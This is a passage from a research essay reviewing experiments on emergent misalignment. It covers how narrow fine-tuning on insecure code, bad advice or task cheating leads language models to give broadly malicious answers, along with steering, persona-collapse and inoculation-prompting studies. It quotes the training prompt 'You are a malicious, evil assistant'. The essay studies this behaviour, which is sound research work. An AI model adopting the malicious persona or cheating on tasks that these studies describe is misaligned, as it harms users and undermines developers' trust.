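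Across twelve combinations of open models and training sets, fine-tuned models gave less evil answers to questions further from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07. This strongly supports the similarity view, but the −0.73 figure overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any one question. Li and colleagues sorted the questions by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 before calculating the correlation, which removes much of the variation between individual questions.

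Distance from the training data may also be a proxy for how open-ended a question is. In three of the four training sets, the closest questions were also more open-ended, and a request for advice leaves more room for an evil answer than a request for a translation does. For insecure code, however, distance predicted the results even though it was not strongly linked to open-endedness.

The format of the training examples mattered too. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as small computer programs that returned the same advice. Presenting harmful or odd content as code, rather than as ordinary advice or conversation, reduced the rate of broad misalignment by 52.5 percent on average. If the model were judging only what sort of agent would give such advice, the format should matter less. A defender of the character view could reply that code also hides intent, because a line in a program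 might be test data that nobody means to follow.

Researchers also disagree about whether different kinds of harmful training change the same thing inside a model. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes findings by Soligo and colleagues that models trained on different narrow harms develop a similar internal direction, meaning a pattern of activity that distinguishes misaligned answers from aligned ones. Soligo and colleagues argue that general misalignment is a more stable solution than harm confined to one subject and fits the training examples better. A model might then become broadly harmful because that is easier to learn, without inferring anything about the Assistant.

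Li and colleagues found that the similarity between directions depends on the training sets. In an Olmo model, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction from its activity cut its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised them to 15.3 percent. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that all these models share a single malicious character.

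In a Qwen model, the directions from bad medical advice and from unpopular tastes, such as a liking for recorder solos, had a similarity of 0.80. These subjects have little in common, so the shared direction must represent something more general. It could be, for example, a conversational format, giving an answer that most people would reject, or a provocative character, and the similarity alone doesn't show which.

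To test the character view more directly, Li and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with the original models prompted to be evil. Across four models, the correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.75 after fine-tuning but only −0.08 with the evil prompt. They conclude that fine-tuning does something different from a general switch to an evil persona. However, the results varied widely between models. For Olmo, the correlation was about the same with the evil prompt (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65), while for Gemma it was strongly positive with the prompt (0.69).

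The comparison also tests only a crude version of the character view. Under the persona selection model, the Assistant's character can depend on the conversation, so an evil character would appear more often in situations like those in training. Distance may also partly measure character, because Li and colleagues calculated it from the model's representations. Two questions could be close because both come from a trusting person who could be harmed by a careless answer. To separate the explanations, researchers would need pairs of questions that are equally close in subject and format but differ in whether they give a malicious adviser a chance to do harm.

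### The Assistant that went missing

Training on bad advice can weaken good features as well as strengthen bad ones. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* used the same method as Wang and colleagues' search for the toxic persona, but examined the 1,000 features in GPT-4o whose activity fell the most after training on bad advice. Several of them are most active in passages that explain something, answer questions, or give sensible advice.

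The feature that weakened the most, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, is usually strongest at the marker that begins each of the Assistant's replies. When the researchers added it back to the misaligned models while the models were answering, the rates of misaligned and incoherent answers each fell below 1 percent in every model. Restoring other helpful features also reduced misalignment but made the answers less coherent.

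The opposite change, subtracting many of the helpful features from the original GPT-4o, did little to make it misaligned, but adding a toxic persona feature did make it misaligned. OpenAI therefore describes the toxic features as causing misalignment and the helpful ones as protecting against it.

This pattern partly fits the character view. If the model divides its probability among possible characters, making a malicious one more likely must make others less likely, including the usual Assistant. Weakening the assistant persona feature made the answers abstract and whimsical, not villainous. The character view can explain this too, because many other characters could take the Assistant's place. But the whole effect is harder to attribute to one hidden character, since a toxic persona and a missing Assistant seem to contribute separately.

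The result is also evidence against lasting damage as the main explanation. If bad advice had destroyed the model's representation of the Assistant, strengthening a single existing feature probably wouldn't have restored it so cleanly. Wang and colleagues also undid the effect of insecure code easily, which supports the same conclusion. But these tests covered only the Assistant's own answers, and damage might still appear when the model plays someone else.

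### A tour guide who can't decide

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that harmful fine-tuning weakens a model's ability to represent characters and tell them apart, whether or not it also gives the Assistant a worse character. Their main tests of this covered two GPT models and two Qwen models, each in its original form and after training on secure or insecure code.

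Each model played 100 characters, including a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants. In each role, it answered 30 questions about moral values on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times each. One asked whether all children need to learn respect for authority. Costa and Vicente then calculated two measures:

susceptibility *S* = average over questions of the standard deviation between characters' mean ratings

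robustness *R* = 1 / (average standard deviation of one character's repeated ratings)

*S* is high when different characters give different answers, and *R* is high when each character gives the same answer every time. For example, suppose there are only two characters and one question. If their mean ratings are 3 and 4, *S* is 0.5, and if the means are 1 and 5, *S* is 2. If the tour guide answers 3 and 4 equally often, the standard deviation of its answers is 0.5 and *R* is 2. If it answers 1 and 5 equally often, *R* falls to 0.5.

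After training on insecure code, *S* rose by 70 percent on average and *R* fell by 75 percent. The characters contradicted themselves more often and gave more extreme answers. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19 to 73 percent. The models' scores on a general knowledge test did not clearly fall, and GPT-4o still made no mistakes on a simple lookup task with the same response format, so the changes weren't just due to a loss of the ability to answer questions.

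Much of this change also occurred without harmful training. After training on secure code, *R* fell by 60 percent, and 48 percent of GPT-4o's answers were at the ends of the scale. Fine-tuning on either kind of code seems to make role-play less stable, and insecure code adds a smaller effect. Training on bad medical, financial or sports advice affected *S* much less in two Qwen models, raising it by 4 to 16 percent, but these runs also used gentler training settings.

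The rise in *S* doesn't obviously fit the name "collapse" either. If a model were losing the ability to tell characters apart, the characters' average answers should become more alike, but a higher *S* means they became less alike. Costa and Vicente interpret the rise as a loss of nuance in which each character moves towards "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". That is plausible, but it would mean *S* measures polarization more than the ability to distinguish a tour guide from a soldier.

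An earlier abstract by Costa and Vicente reported average changes of 55 percent in *S* and 65 percent in *R* across models that included DeepSeek-V3.1. They later left that model out of the main analysis because both kinds of training had made its ordinary answers largely incoherent. Excluding it was reasonable, but with DeepSeek added to the four current models, the average rise in *S* would be about 58 percent instead of 70.

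Another comparison counts more strongly against the idea of a malicious Assistant. Costa and Vicente had original models play eight toxic characters, such as a vengeful prison guard. The characters rated caring for others and fairness low. Models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, still rated both high, and most also rated loyalty, authority and purity higher than before. None of the eight characters had this profile. But a malicious character could lie about its values, and a model that had drifted towards answering "strongly agree" would rate everything high.

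Costa and Vicente also measured how many independent ways one Qwen model's representations of 1,000 characters differed. In the last layer, this number fell 10.5 percent after training on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only half a point. This comparison covers one model and one training run for each kind of code, so it is a reason to look for damage in other models but not yet good evidence that damage causes the harmful answers.

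A more convincing test would keep the characters from changing during harmful training. Costa and Vicente suggest doing this by adding a second training goal that preserves the model's role-play answers. If the Assistant still became harmful while the tour guide stayed consistent, collapse couldn't be necessary for emergent misalignment.

### Telling a model that it is evil

In the original experiments, training on insecure code no longer made models broadly misaligned when the users in the training data asked for that code. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this control into a method in *Inoculation Prompting*. They add a sentence to the training prompts that requests or describes the unwanted behaviour, fine-tune on the same answers, and remove the sentence for testing. If the sentence accounts for the bad answers, training should change the model's behaviour less when the sentence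 is absent.

The first test of the method used behaviour with no moral content. GPT-4.1 was trained on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in all capitals, and it normally picked up both habits. When the training prompts included the sentence "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English and often still used capitals. When the sentence was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish without them.

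The researchers then tested the method on emergent misalignment from three sources: insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes. They added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during each kind of training. When the sentence was absent at test time, these models gave far fewer misaligned answers than models trained without it. They still wrote insecure code, cheated or expressed odd tastes, so they had learned the narrow habit mostly without becoming misaligned in other ways. The researchers repeated each kind of training three times and found similar effects in GPT-4.1 mini and a Qwen model.

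The benefit depended on the meaning of the added sentence, not just on having extra text in training that was missing from the test. For insecure code, a prompt saying that the model's code often contained subtle errors also worked, but a placebo prompt with nearly the same wording, which said only that users often asked for code, did not.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the added sentence "explains away" the malice that the model would otherwise infer from the examples. The persona selection model explains the original control experiment in much the same way. The character view predicts the new result, since only the reason for the answers changed.

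But the experiment with Spanish shows that the method also works when character isn't involved, and the researchers offer a more general explanation. Training changes a model more when the model gave the example's answer a low probability. Each training step raises the score of the example's next word in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gave that word. If *p* is 10 percent, this factor is 0.9. If an added sentence makes a flawed answer more likely and raises *p* to 90 percent, the factor falls to 0.1, and training on that answer has little effect on the model.

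In the experiment with unpopular tastes, the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" reduced the harm from training on answers that expressed a taste for recorder solos, even though the prompt doesn't mention music. If the method works by making the answers less surprising, the model must already have associated evil assistants with odd tastes. That association could come from a theory of evil characters, or from fictional villains who have odd tastes, such as a love of organ music.

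Another experiment shows that an arbitrary association can be enough. The researchers taught a Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capital letters. They then trained it on answers that were both in Spanish and in capitals, with "You are Bob" in the prompts. This reduced the model's use of Spanish about as well as mentioning the language directly. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on its use of capitals. The names had no connection with either habit before the experiment, so the model needed only to have learned that Bob and Spanish go together.

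The wording of the successful prompt is also hard to reconcile with essentialism. Children expected Rose's habit to last longer when they heard that she "is a carrot-eater", and "You are a malicious, evil assistant" attributes a nature just as directly. If the model treated malice as part of the Assistant's nature, as being a cow is part of Edith's, the malice should have persisted after the prompt was removed, but it mostly didn't. The model seems to treat the description as a role for the current conversation.

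The reframing still partly resembles the story about giants and elves, which weakened children's belief that Zarpies' behaviour was inborn but not their readiness to generalize. The inoculated models similarly kept the narrow habit without drawing a broader conclusion from it. But the children learned of a cause in the Zarpies' surroundings, while the sentence in the models' prompts described the assistant as evil and gave no outside cause.

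Inoculated models still gave misaligned answers very occasionally without a special prompt. They could give many more when a short prompt mentioned the security of their code, even though it didn't ask for malice. Models from the original control experiment behaved similarly. Inoculation therefore seems to confine the bad character to certain contexts without removing it. The wording of the inoculation prompt also matters, since calling the assistant "evil" worked somewhat less well than mentioning malice. The study covered only fine-tuning on written examples, so it doesn't show what happens when a model learns from scores for its own answers.

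### What would need a hidden cause

A model could produce most of these results by learning only which traits tend to occur together in text. People who defend fixed moral rules also tend to reject utilitarian arguments, and characters who boast of terrible taste also tend to make offensive remarks. A model that has learned these patterns can extend a lesson about harassment to an opinion about duty, or a lesson about music to an opinion about dictators, without representing an underlying cause that the traits share. The experiment with Bob supports this explanation most directly, because the researchers made up the association.

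When OpenAI's researchers restored one feature inside the model, its misaligned answers nearly disappeared. This steering result shows that a hidden cause affects the model's conduct on many subjects, but not that the model reasons about hidden causes. A thermostat also has an internal part that controls the heating in every room of a house, and it has no beliefs about natures. The model's reasoning would be essentialist only if it represented the traits of the Assistant, or of anyone else, as effects of a shared cause.

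A single cause is a poor explanation even of what drives these models. Toxic features and the absence of the Assistant contribute separately, bad medical advice and insecure code can involve unrelated directions, and a model can write about enslaving humanity while rating fairness highly. This looks more like the web of causes that Hampton and colleagues called causal homeostasis.

Researchers could test for a belief in a shared cause by adapting the experiment proposed for flurps to fine-tuning. They might invent a type of assistant called a Tessel and train two models on documents in which Tessels round numbers down and leave out people's names. One model's documents would attribute both habits to a flaw that every Tessel has from the start. The other model's documents would attribute each habit to a different customer's request. Both sets of documents would mention the two habits together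 equally often. The researchers would then fine-tune each model to round numbers down as a Tessel for a new customer who had made neither request, and check whether it also started leaving out names.

A model that had learned only that the habits go together should extend the lesson equally in both versions. If it extended the lesson much further when the habits had a shared source, it would be using a belief about why they go together. As with the flurps, a third version with no explanation would show whether the model assumes a shared source by default.
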